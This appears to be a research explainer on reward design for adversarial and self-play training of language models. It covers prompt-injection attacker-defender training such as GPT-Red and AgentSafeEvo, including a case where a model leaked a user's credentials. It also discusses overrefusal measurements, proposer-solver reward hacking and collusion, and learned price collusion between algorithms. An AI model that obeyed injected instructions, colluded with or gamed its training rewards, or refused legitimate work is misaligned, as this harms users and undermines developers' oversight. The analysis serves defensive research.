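With separate rewards, both roles earn a point when the attack succeeds and the defender also completes its task, whereas with a joint reward they never both earn a point. An attack and a task can realistically succeed together. In one example that Wallace and colleagues published, GPT-5.3-codex leaked a user's credentials and then correctly answered the user's question about Apple's accounts.

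The defender gets 2 by resisting the attack and finishing the job, as the designer wants, so this outcome is not a joint gain over that one. But it can be a joint gain over a safe failure, where the defender resists but gives up the job. If finishing the job were worth two points and resisting one, a successful attack with the job done would give the attacker 1 and the defender 2, while a safe failure would give them 0 and 1. A defender too weak to do both would then learn to finish the job and let the attack through, which also rewards the attacker. Making resistance worth more than the job removes this incentive.

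The danger is also smaller if attacks don't affect whether the defender finishes its job. The job reward would then depend only on the defender's own behavior, like the format reward in Self-RedTeam, and the game would have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. But planted text can distract a model from its job, so this holds only approximately.

The joint reward has a different weakness in that it never rewards the defender for stopping. Suppose a defender that carries on always finishes the job and resists the attack with probability p. Carrying on then earns p on average and stopping earns 0, so the defender should carry on even when the attack will almost certainly succeed. With separate rewards of two points for resisting and one for finishing the job, carrying on earns 2p + 1 on average and stopping earns 2, so the defender should stop when p is below one-half.

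A designer could combine the advantages of both by giving the defender a reward of 1 for resisting and finishing, 0.3 for stopping safely, and 0 after a successful attack. No outcome would then reward both roles, and the defender would still have a reason to stop when p is below 0.3.

Wallace and colleagues do not publish the formula they used. They say they check for "attacker success and defender completion of the underlying task", and that the defender should ignore malicious instructions and solve its original task. In its July announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI describes the defenders as "rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks". These descriptions fit either version.

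### Discouraging overrefusal without the attacker's help

An attacker rewarded only for successful injections gains nothing from provoking overrefusal, unlike the attacker in Self-RedTeam, which is also rewarded for needless refusals. The defender's own reward therefore has to discourage overrefusal. In indirect injections, the reward for completing the job can do this, because an agent that abandons every job never receives it.

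*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite arrangement for agents that use tools. The defender gains or loses one point for safety and one point for completing the legitimate part of the job. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's average score over several attempts. Although the defender's two rewards are separate, the game is zero-sum, so no outcome rewards both roles. If an attack succeeds and the defender still completes the job, both score 0.

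This arrangement gives the attacker an incentive to stop a safe defender from finishing its task, which raises the attacker's reward from −2 to 0. The AgentSafeEvo attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs, so it could create an impossible task. The training algorithm gives less weight to tasks on which all the defender's attempts score alike, which would include impossible ones, but it doesn't change the attacker's reward for those tasks.

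AgentSafeEvo made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both safer and better at completing tasks. On Agent-SafetyBench, the attack success rate fell from 49.1 to 17.8 percent, while training against a fixed attacker lowered it to 31.0 percent. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks the model completed while under attack rose from 53.6 to 66.5 percent. The experiments don't include an attacker rewarded only for unsafe behavior, so they can't show whether also rewarding it for failed tasks helped.

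Direct injections need a different safeguard because a defender can obey a rule such as "never reveal this PIN" by refusing everything. The direct-injection tasks for GPT-Red expand on a dataset built at OpenAI and described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The dataset includes tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure. For instance, the developer gives the model a password and states that it is not confidential, so the model should share it when asked.

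Guo and colleagues measured the effect of these tasks by training GPT-5-Mini with and without them, against an attacker that did not learn. Higher is better in every column.

| Training tasks | Resistance to injections | Avoiding overrefusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the overrefusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
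| Also without tasks that set a single rule | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the overrefusal tasks, the model looked slightly safer but became much less helpful. Most of the lost helpfulness came back when Guo and colleagues also removed the simplest tasks, which suggests that the simplest tasks had been teaching the model to refuse. The overrefusal tasks helped less on unfamiliar material. After full training, the model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on overrefusal tests resembling the training tasks, but fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on tests adapted from another dataset.

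Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they kept the overrefusal tasks for GPT-Red. If they did, and gave the roles symmetric rewards on those tasks, the attacker would earn a reward when the defender refused needlessly.

### Paying for helpfulness on separate prompts

The AdvGRPO defender learns helpfulness from ordinary benign requests that the attacker never touches. Bullwinkel and colleagues make these half of each defender batch, with attacks as the other half. GPT-4.1 judges the responses on scales from 0 to 10. If a is how closely a response matches the request's intent, c is how harmful it is and d is how detailed it is, then:

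attack score A = a(c + d)/200

helpfulness score H = ad/100

The defender's reward is 1 − A on an attack and H on a benign request. A defender that refused everything would score close to 1 on attacks and 0 on benign requests, averaging about one-half, while one that handled both well would average close to 1.

No round can reward both the attacker for a success and the defender for helpfulness, because the two never occur on the same prompt. The attacker also earns a reward for writing coherent, on-topic prompts, but in single-turn training the defender cannot affect that reward. The attacker cannot affect H. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, if one treats the rewards as ordinary payoffs and ignores the KL penalties.

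Under the attack score, the defender can still earn more for a refusal than for a careful deflection. Suppose a response to a harmful request explains the general science without giving dangerous help, and the judge gives it a = 5, c = 0 and d = 8. Then A is 0.2 and the defender earns 0.8, whereas a flat refusal with a = 0 earns 1. AdvGame's judge ranks careful deflections above refusals.

This caused little or no additional overrefusal on XSTest. The Qwen defender answered 95.6 percent of the benign prompts both before and after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 93.6 percent after training against a 14-billion-parameter one. AdvGame's Qwen defender also scored close to its untrained model on this test.

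The helpfulness reward may have prevented a fall in XSTest compliance, but the published ablations all keep that reward. They change how the algorithm combines rewards, how often it switches between the roles, and whether the attacker trains first. Compliance stayed between 95.6 and 96.9 percent in every case.

### Invalid attacks

An attacker with too much freedom can win without finding a weakness in the defender, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. Wallace and colleagues give invalid attacks zero reward. Programs and language models check the attacks, and the rules can limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool response it replaces. When the attacker replaces an image, it must also keep the original task solvable, which prevents the kind of sabotage AgentSafeEvo's rewards encourage.

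Whether a zero reward discourages invalid attacks depends on what a failed valid attack earns. If failure also earns zero, an invalid attack is worse only because it has no chance of success, and against a very strong defender a valid attack has little chance either. If failure earns −1, as it could where the rewards are symmetric, an attacker that is likely to lose would earn more by submitting an invalid attack. Zero therefore has to be the lowest possible reward, or the penalty for invalid attacks has to be larger. Some systems avoid the problem by filtering out bad tasks before training.

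Tasks based on harmful requests have two extra filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to transform it, for example by translating it, because the response would give the user little new information. The other rejects attacks that do not look like plausible user conversations.

After inspecting examples, Wallace and colleagues describe their checks as highly effective, but they give no error rates. Their attackers found mistakes in programs that graded direct injections. In one case, a rule banned symbols and pictograms, and the program counted an ordinary reply in Chinese as a violation. The attacker gains from such a mistake and the defender loses, so this isn't collusion, but it could teach the defender to refuse legitimate requests to reply in Chinese.

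Guo and colleagues warned that without rewards a program can check, the goals of an attacker and defender trained together might drift away from real robustness. The Chinese example shows that a program can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models, describes improved test grading that removes ambiguity and is harder to exploit.

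### Training against several defenders

In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single method would work on all of them.

In an early run, one attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. The attacks it found for each defender did not always work when replayed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each opponent's particular weaknesses. There is no matching measurement for an attacker trained against one defender, so the size of the benefit from training against several is unclear.

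Attacks also became repetitive when Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4.1 alone. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording reduced a standard measure of overlap between attacks from 0.42 to 0.30, but the attack success rate fell from 83.9 to 73.4 percent, and the attacks still relied on a few similar framings. They attribute the repetition to the reward, which favors whatever works and gives no credit for trying a different strategy. They suggest training against a varied group of defenders as a possible remedy, because this changes what works.

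A group of defenders should also make collusion harder, because colluding with one would earn the attacker no reward against the others. Collusion could still happen, because GPT-Red can test its opponent before attacking and might learn to recognise a particular defender and treat it differently.

Cross-play between checkpoints gives some evidence against collusion. In a smaller experiment on the IH-Challenge tasks, later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. Collusion with the current defender would not explain the improvement against older versions.

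The way OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 adds a further safeguard against collusion. GPT-Red had finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6, so only the defender was learning at that stage, and the two could not develop new ways to collude by adapting to each other. GPT-5.6 could still be vulnerable to any types of attack that GPT-Red did not generate.

### Robustness and the missing overrefusal figures

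GPT-Red is a strong attacker outside its training tasks. On scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a public prompt-injection competition, it found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human participants.

For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, then trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out whole datasets and the entire area of agentic coding. The model's success rate against the held-out attacks rose above 50 percent in every group and reached 89 percent in the best one. In a new exercise on the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded.

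The improvement on direct injections was larger. On one especially difficult class of attacks, the share resisted rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. The July announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed against 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. That rate is per attempt, and a persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.05 percent chance of success, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

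These comparisons can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways. The controlled evidence comes from the smaller experiment on the IH-Challenge tasks. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts. Gains also varied by type of attack. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resists jailbreaks for harmful requests about as well as its recent predecessors. GPT-Red had less training on these jailbreaks.

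There is much less evidence on overrefusal. Wallace and colleagues say they evaluated it but give no results in the paper. The announcement mentions "targeted over refusal tasks" and concludes that normal capabilities "remain unaffected", but it also gives no figures. By comparison, Guo and colleagues reported that their smaller model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66 after training, even with the overrefusal tasks included.

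A high rate of completed jobs would not rule out overrefusal either. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the setup instructions in a file. The agent should obey them, even though they come from a tool response, as an indirect injection would. An agent that had learned to ignore every instruction in a file would fail this request but still complete jobs that only require it to find information. An overrefusal test for GPT-5.6 would need to include such requests and report how often the model carried them out before and after training on GPT-Red's attacks.

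## Proposer and solver: a model that sets its own problems

The attackers in the safety systems mostly start from requests or tasks that people supplied. In proposer-solver training, one role invents problems and the other solves them, so a model can keep training after its developers run out of problems. The designer wants problems slightly beyond the solver's current ability, and the proposer's reward has to serve as a proxy for that goal.

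Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a system in which one model plays both roles. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. Python runs the program, which weeds out broken ones and supplies the correct output. The solver then has to work out one of the three pieces (program, input or output) from the others. It makes several attempts at each problem and earns 1 for each correct answer. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns:

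0 if s = 0 or s = 1

1 − s otherwise

This rule improves on an older scheme from robotics, described in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025). The older scheme rewards the proposer whenever the solver fails, so it rewards impossible problems most. Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points without using any human-written problems.

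Leaving aside penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers, the two roles' average rewards add up to one on every problem the solver solves at least some of the time. On an impossible problem, both get zero. The roles therefore can't raise their combined reward above one by colluding, but they can still score well on problems that teach nothing. For example, the proposer might write a program that multiplies many large numbers and prints whether the fiftieth digit is odd. The solver can't do the arithmetic, so it guesses and is right half the time. Each role averages 0.5, the same as on an instructive problem of equal difficulty.

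Zhao and colleagues say that problems of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward, but their formula gives 0.875 for a problem solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved half the time. *SPICE* (2025), a system that writes questions from documents, gives its highest reward at a success rate of 50 percent. The digit-guessing problem would receive the maximum reward under that rule.

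### Rewarding agreement

Some systems also do without correct answers. Agent0, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes it, trains its solver on whichever answer the model gives most often. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested when this kind of training fails. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to predict the output of Python programs that it also wrote. The solver gave 16 answers to each question, and Pu and colleagues compared two ways of scoring them:

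grounded reward = 1 if the answer matches the output from Python, otherwise 0

self-consistency reward = number of the 16 answers that match this one, including itself, divided by 16

Rewarding agreement among a model's answers can make the model more accurate. If eight of 16 answers are correct and the other eight are all different mistakes, each correct answer earns 8/16 and each mistake earns 1/16. Training then makes the correct answer more probable, even though the reward depends only on agreement. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the error.

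The proposer's reward depends on eight further answers from the solver:

proposer reward = 1 − share of the eight answers that match the reference

The reference is Python's output for a grounded proposer and the proposer's own claimed output for an ungrounded one. An ungrounded proposer can therefore earn the full point by claiming a false output, because every correct answer then counts as a failure. As written, the formula also gives the full point for an impossible problem, whereas Absolute Zero gives nothing.

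A filter, separate from the rewards, selects the problems the solver trains on. It admits only programs that run successfully and give the same output twice. It does not check the solver's answers or the proposer's claim. With the filter off, every response the software can parse enters the training pool.

### Seven configurations

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the one with an ungrounded proposer, a grounded solver and the filter on. They repeated all seven in a small artificial language with 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else. A valid program in this language always returns a single integer, so its output is never ambiguous. The last two columns give the solver's prediction accuracy on test problems.

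| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
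| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every filtered run learned, but every unfiltered run fell to near zero, well below the untrained model. The filtered runs also improved at two tasks outside the training objective, predicting inputs and writing code, but the unfiltered runs collapsed on both.

The exception is the small language, where solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter. The filter is meant to ensure unambiguous outputs, which the interpreter already guarantees. Solvers trained on agreement still collapsed.

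The test in the small language used only 150 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The two collapses are much larger than that, but the gains of 7 to 10 points in the filtered runs could be partly chance. The scores of 0.58 without a filter and 0.60 with one are too close to tell apart.

### How both roles can win while the solver fails

The self-consistency reward lets both roles gain together. Suppose the solver answers "0" to every question. All 16 answers agree, so each earns the full point. The correct output is rarely 0, so a grounded proposer also earns nearly the full point. Both roles earn less in the example with eight correct answers, where the solver's answers average 0.28 and the proposer earns about 0.5. If the correct output is never 0, both roles earn their maximum, so the arrangement is also a Nash equilibrium. It fits the definition of collusion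 because both roles score well while the solver learns nothing.

Something close to this happened in the unfiltered Python runs. Pu and colleagues measured the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy, and found that it approached 1 within about 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers to a problem almost always matched each other but were almost always wrong. Once all 16 answers match, they earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce and the solver has little chance of recovering.

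Pu and colleagues say that the solver's attempts agree most easily on ambiguous problems. For example, a program might print a set of words in an order that changes from run to run. It has no single right output to work out, so the attempts can all settle on the same stock reply. When a program is clear, attempts that follow the code correctly reach its actual output and disagree with any that give a stock reply. Bad problems can therefore earn more reward than good ones, so low rewards don't reliably limit their influence.

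The collusive equilibrium still exists with the filter on, because a solver could answer "0" to every clear program too. The filter seems to have kept training away from that equilibrium by favoring correct answers early in training. The evidence is encouraging for runs of up to 700 steps, but it doesn't rule out collapse in a filtered run.

According to Pu and colleagues, unfiltered solvers with a grounded reward failed for a different reason. The training pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or how decimals were displayed, so the reward no longer reflected the quality of an answer. This explains why learning would stall, but not why the model lost nearly all its initial accuracy.

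### Why access to the truth made the collapse faster

Among the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the one with a grounded proposer collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured problems, on which the solver reaches a consensus most quickly. This explanation fits poorly with their claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, and they do not report how clean each proposer's problems were.

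The payoffs may also explain this result. A grounded proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are actually wrong, so training pushes it toward problems on which the solver is confidently mistaken. A self-consistency reward then reinforces those mistakes. An ungrounded proposer is worse at finding such problems because its own claimed outputs are often wrong. But the same incentive did no visible harm when the filter was on, and accuracy was 0.67 with either proposer.

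The difference in speed may also be due to chance, since it comes from comparing two runs. In *GASP* (2026), a related system for coding problems, the problems lost their variety at different points in different runs of the same method.

### Loosening the filter

Pu and colleagues then let through a fraction ε of the rejected programs, using an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency reward. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems hardly changed (0.668 instead of 0.674). Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

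A developer who watched only a broader average over several kinds of test would have missed this complete collapse of the skill being trained. That average was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below its starting value only at ε = 0.70. The gap during training gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires correct answers for at least a sample of the problems.

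Even under the strict filter, learning eventually stagnated, and late in training fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited capacity to invent new problems at the right difficulty for the solver, not to the filter, because the share admitted stayed about the same as ε rose to 0.20. When they trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then raised ε to 0.05, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter throughout. They conclude that loosening the filter does not help even after the model has stabilised. But the run that used ε = 0.05 from the beginning reached 0.668, so either the late change itself did harm or results vary considerably between runs.

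### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues argue that filtering matters more than reward design, because the strict filter prevented collapse under every reward they tested and no reward prevented it without the filter. The Python results support this for the rewards in the table. The small-language results are a counterexample to the general claim, since the solver's reward determined which unfiltered runs collapsed there.

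Filters and rewards also overlap more than the experiment implies. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the solver learns nothing from that question. Giving zero reward to every answer to an ambiguous program would therefore protect the solver in much the same way as removing the program. None of the tested rewards included such a rule, so the experiment compares rewards that don't account for ambiguity with a filter designed to detect it.

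Filtering can also fail to prevent harm. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on games it wrote itself, after checking that each game's code was valid and ran. When they stopped training the designer role and removed its memory of earlier games, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 50.2 before any training to 40.5. Their checks were looser than the filter in *Survive or Collapse*, so this result doesn't refute the claim about strict filtering, but it shows that checking that a game's code is valid and runs is not enough.

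The proposer can write useless problems even when checking is perfect. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible, so the proposer wrote a related, easier theorem for each one still unsolved. The proposer's reward was a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score. A third role, the Guide, set the quality score by judging whether the new theorem was relevant and clearly stated.

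Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write theorems that were difficult but had little mathematical content. More than 80 percent of them came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more solvable problems to train on but solved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually solve 65.5 percent of the targets without the Guide and 67.1 percent with it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which their estimates varied when they left out some of the data.

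Both versions still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, this advantage disappeared. Strict checking therefore kept training stable, but the proposer's instructions and reward determined whether its problems were worth solving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same drift towards artificial complexity by having the proposer try to increase a measure of diversity.

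### Paying for regret

A designer can also reward the proposer for problems that someone else could solve but the learner cannot. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced this idea for agents that navigate mazes, in a method called PAIRED. One network designs a maze, and two agents try to solve it. The designer's reward is its estimate of the learner's regret, meaning how much better the learner could have done:

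regret = second agent's score − learner's score

The second agent earns the same amount, and the learner earns the negative of that amount. The table uses invented scores to compare this reward with the two simpler ones.

| Task | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Pay for failure | Absolute Zero's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
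| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for the learner's failures does best by setting impossible tasks. If it is rewarded for regret instead, those tasks earn it nothing, because the second agent fails them too. Once the learner masters a task, the regret on that task also falls to zero, so the designer has to find a harder one.

Regret and Absolute Zero's reward agree on these three tasks but differ on guessing games. If both agents guess correctly half the time, regret is zero, but Absolute Zero's reward is 0.5. PAIRED loses some of this advantage in practice because it subtracts the learner's average score from the second agent's best score over several attempts. With four attempts at a coin toss, the second agent's best score averages 15/16, so the estimated regret is about 0.44 even though neither agent can do better than chance.

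### When the designer and the second agent cooperate

The learnable task earns the designer a reward only if the second agent can do it. Suppose the second agent also scores 0.2 on that task, and the designer offers only the trivial task. Regret is zero on all three tasks, so the designer cannot gain by offering a different one. The second agent cannot gain by learning a task it is never given, and the learner already gets the maximum score on the trivial task. This is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody learns the learnable task.

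The designer and the second agent can break the deadlock by cooperating. If the designer switches to the learnable task and the second agent masters it at the same time, each earns 0.8. The learner then loses 0.8 until it masters the task too. Dennis and colleagues assume this kind of coordination in their main theorem. They treat the designer and the second agent as a single player in a zero-sum game against the learner, so the minimax theorem applies. At equilibrium, the learner has the smallest worst-case regret that any strategy can achieve. Without assuming coordination, they prove only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent on every task, which is also true in the deadlock.

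But the same cooperation can produce useless tasks. In a maze with two identical doors and a prize behind one of them, the designer and the second agent can agree on which door hides the prize. The second agent then always finds it, while the learner finds it half the time, for a regret of 0.5. The learner cannot fix this by memorising the door, because the pair can change it, so guessing is the best it can do. The designer has no incentive to offer a useful task on which regret is below 0.5. The two roles are colluding, since they keep earning rewards while the learner gains no skill.

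In the experiments, rewarding the designer for regret worked much better than rewarding it for the learner's failures. PAIRED's learner solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a difficult maze in 18 percent, compared with 10 percent and zero for a learner whose designer was rewarded for failures. Dennis and colleagues also tried versions without a fixed second agent, which made coordination impossible, and these did worse than the original. But they also estimated regret differently, so the loss of coordination may not fully explain their worse results.

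### Using hints to measure regret

SPADE adapts regret to language models without a second agent. One model writes a game as a Python program and a hint for it, then plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. Regret is the difference between the two average scores. In one game about tuning an audio system, the model averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, for a regret of 0.35.

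The designer now controls the hint as well as the task, which gives it another way to earn an undeserved reward. Suppose the task is to guess a secret number that the model cannot work out, and the hint narrows it down to two possibilities. The model scores about 0.5 with the hint and almost 0 without it, so the game's regret is high even though the model learns nothing from it. The hint does not break the designer's instruction against revealing the exact answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that the model needs no hints at equilibrium, but they assume that a hint never raises the score above what the model could learn to achieve unaided, and their proof does not cover strategic choice of hints.

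In training, regret makes up 40 percent of the designer's reward. The other 60 percent depends on difficulty, with full marks for games that the model wins between 40 and 60 percent of the time, so a game decided by a coin toss would get full marks for difficulty. This combined reward raised the average benchmark score from 50.2 to 58.3. A reward that needs less computation, based on how far a game's score departed from the recent average for the same skill, raised it to 55.9. The comparison does not include the difficulty component alone, so regret's own contribution is unknown. On the two smaller models, measured regret was negative for long stretches, meaning the hints made the models play worse, yet their average scores still rose by more than 5 points.

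SPADE also needed outside material to keep its games varied. Without documents to draw on, the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the average benchmark score reached only 53.5. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a less obvious form of repetition, in which new questions are worded differently but exercise the same reasoning skill.

Other recent work tries to reward learning more directly. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the gradient from a new problem with the gradient from a fixed set of reference problems. It rewards the proposer when the two point in similar directions, because a small training step on the new problem should then also improve performance on the reference problems. For coding, the reference problems come with correct solutions and do not appear in the proposer's instructions, which makes them harder to copy.

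*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no reference set and rewards the proposer for problems whose gradients match the direction in which the learner is already moving. Problems that the learner has mastered should produce almost no gradient, and unlearnable ones should produce gradients that don't match. However, this reward is reliable only while the learner is improving. If a solver trained on agreement had begun to drift towards a stock answer, the reward could favour problems that pushed it further in that direction.

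## Pricing algorithms: collusion learned without communication

In the unfiltered proposer-solver runs, both roles could score well in a single round, so neither had an incentive to break the arrangement. Collusion is harder for two competing sellers. Both would profit from high prices, but in any one round each would earn more by undercutting the other. Yet pricing algorithms that learn separately and exchange no messages often settle on high prices in simulated markets. Economists have studied this result closely and disagree about its cause.

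### When a threat can hold prices up

Suppose two sellers with equal costs offer the same product and set their prices simultaneously in each round. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and divide evenly if the prices match. In a single round, competition pushes the price down to cost. If both sellers charged the monopoly price, each would earn half the monopoly profit, M/2, but either could take the whole market and earn almost M by undercutting the other by a penny.

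Repetition allows each seller to make a threat, such as charging the monopoly price until someone undercuts and then pricing at cost forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. The two choices are then worth:

keeping the price high: M/2 + δM/2 + δ²M/2 + … = M/(2(1 − δ))

undercutting: M + 0 + 0 + … = M

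Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when δ is at least one-half. The threat is credible because pricing at cost is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither seller could gain by abandoning the punishment alone.

For other markets, let R be each seller's profit at the high price, T the profit from undercutting once, and P the profit under competition. The same comparison gives

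δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This condition holds only if sellers value future reward, because later punishment doesn't deter a seller with a δ of zero. The threat also requires memory, since a seller with no record of past prices cannot respond to a cut. Even when both requirements are met, competing in every round remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome two learning algorithms will reach.

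### Two Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values. Each seller could choose among 15 prices. The state, which is all a seller could see when choosing, consisted of both sellers' prices in the previous round. That makes 225 states and 3,375 combinations of state and price, each with its own entry Q in the table. After charging price a in state s and arriving in state s′, the seller updates one entry:

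new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in state s′]

The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old. Each seller usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, and these random choices become rarer over time. Calvano and colleagues set δ to 0.95. Their products were imperfect substitutes, so the threshold δ for a grim trigger was about 0.4 instead of 0.5.

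They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the combination examined most closely, it was 85 percent over 1,000 sessions, which put profits about 44 percent above the competitive level. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When both sellers settled on the same price, that price was between 1.74 and 1.82 about half the time. The gain fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

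Two controls support the view that memory and concern for the future matter. Sellers with no memory made only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent, and rounding the competitive price up to the grid could account for roughly 12 percent. The gain rose a little as δ fell further, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that a lower δ also changes how fast the algorithm learns.

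### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High prices could also come from sellers that never learned to undercut each other. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for one round. The other seller kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own strategy in the next round.

When both sellers had been charging 1.78 and the first was forced to cut its price, the second dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as punishment followed by forgiveness. They point out that after a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising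 them again, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (*Artificial Collusion*, 2022) object that strategies with no system of reward and punishment can produce the same price pattern. They simplified the game to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which left each seller with 16 possible strategies. In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of the pairs learned to charge the monopoly price after a round of matching prices and the competitive price otherwise, which can be seen as a punishment strategy. Another 2.4 percent learned a grim trigger. About 53 percent ended with strategies that were not in equilibrium, although their prices could still be high.

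Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) test the punishment claim most thoroughly, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, stopped all learning, and tested the finished strategies in several ways. Their collusion index resembles the profit gain but is based on prices, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Test | Result |
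|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for a round | The other seller's price fell in 1,013 pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round | The other seller's price fell in 960 pairs |
| Compare profits with and without the one-round cut | The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs |
| Replace one seller's strategy with the best response to its partner | Profit rose by 17.5 percent on average |
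| Match sellers from different training runs | The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 |

The second row fits poorly with the punishment reading, because a seller that raises its price helps its rival. It doesn't rule that reading out, since a strategy may punish any departure from the agreed price. The fourth row is stronger evidence against it, because a seller could profit by cutting its price and then following a well-chosen plan, instead of returning to its old strategy after one round. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

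Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, reported equilibrium play in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to which deviations each team checked. In their reading, the earlier procedure tests changing one price and then following the learned strategy, while their own tests every possible plan. When they trained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from a best response was still 10.4 percent.

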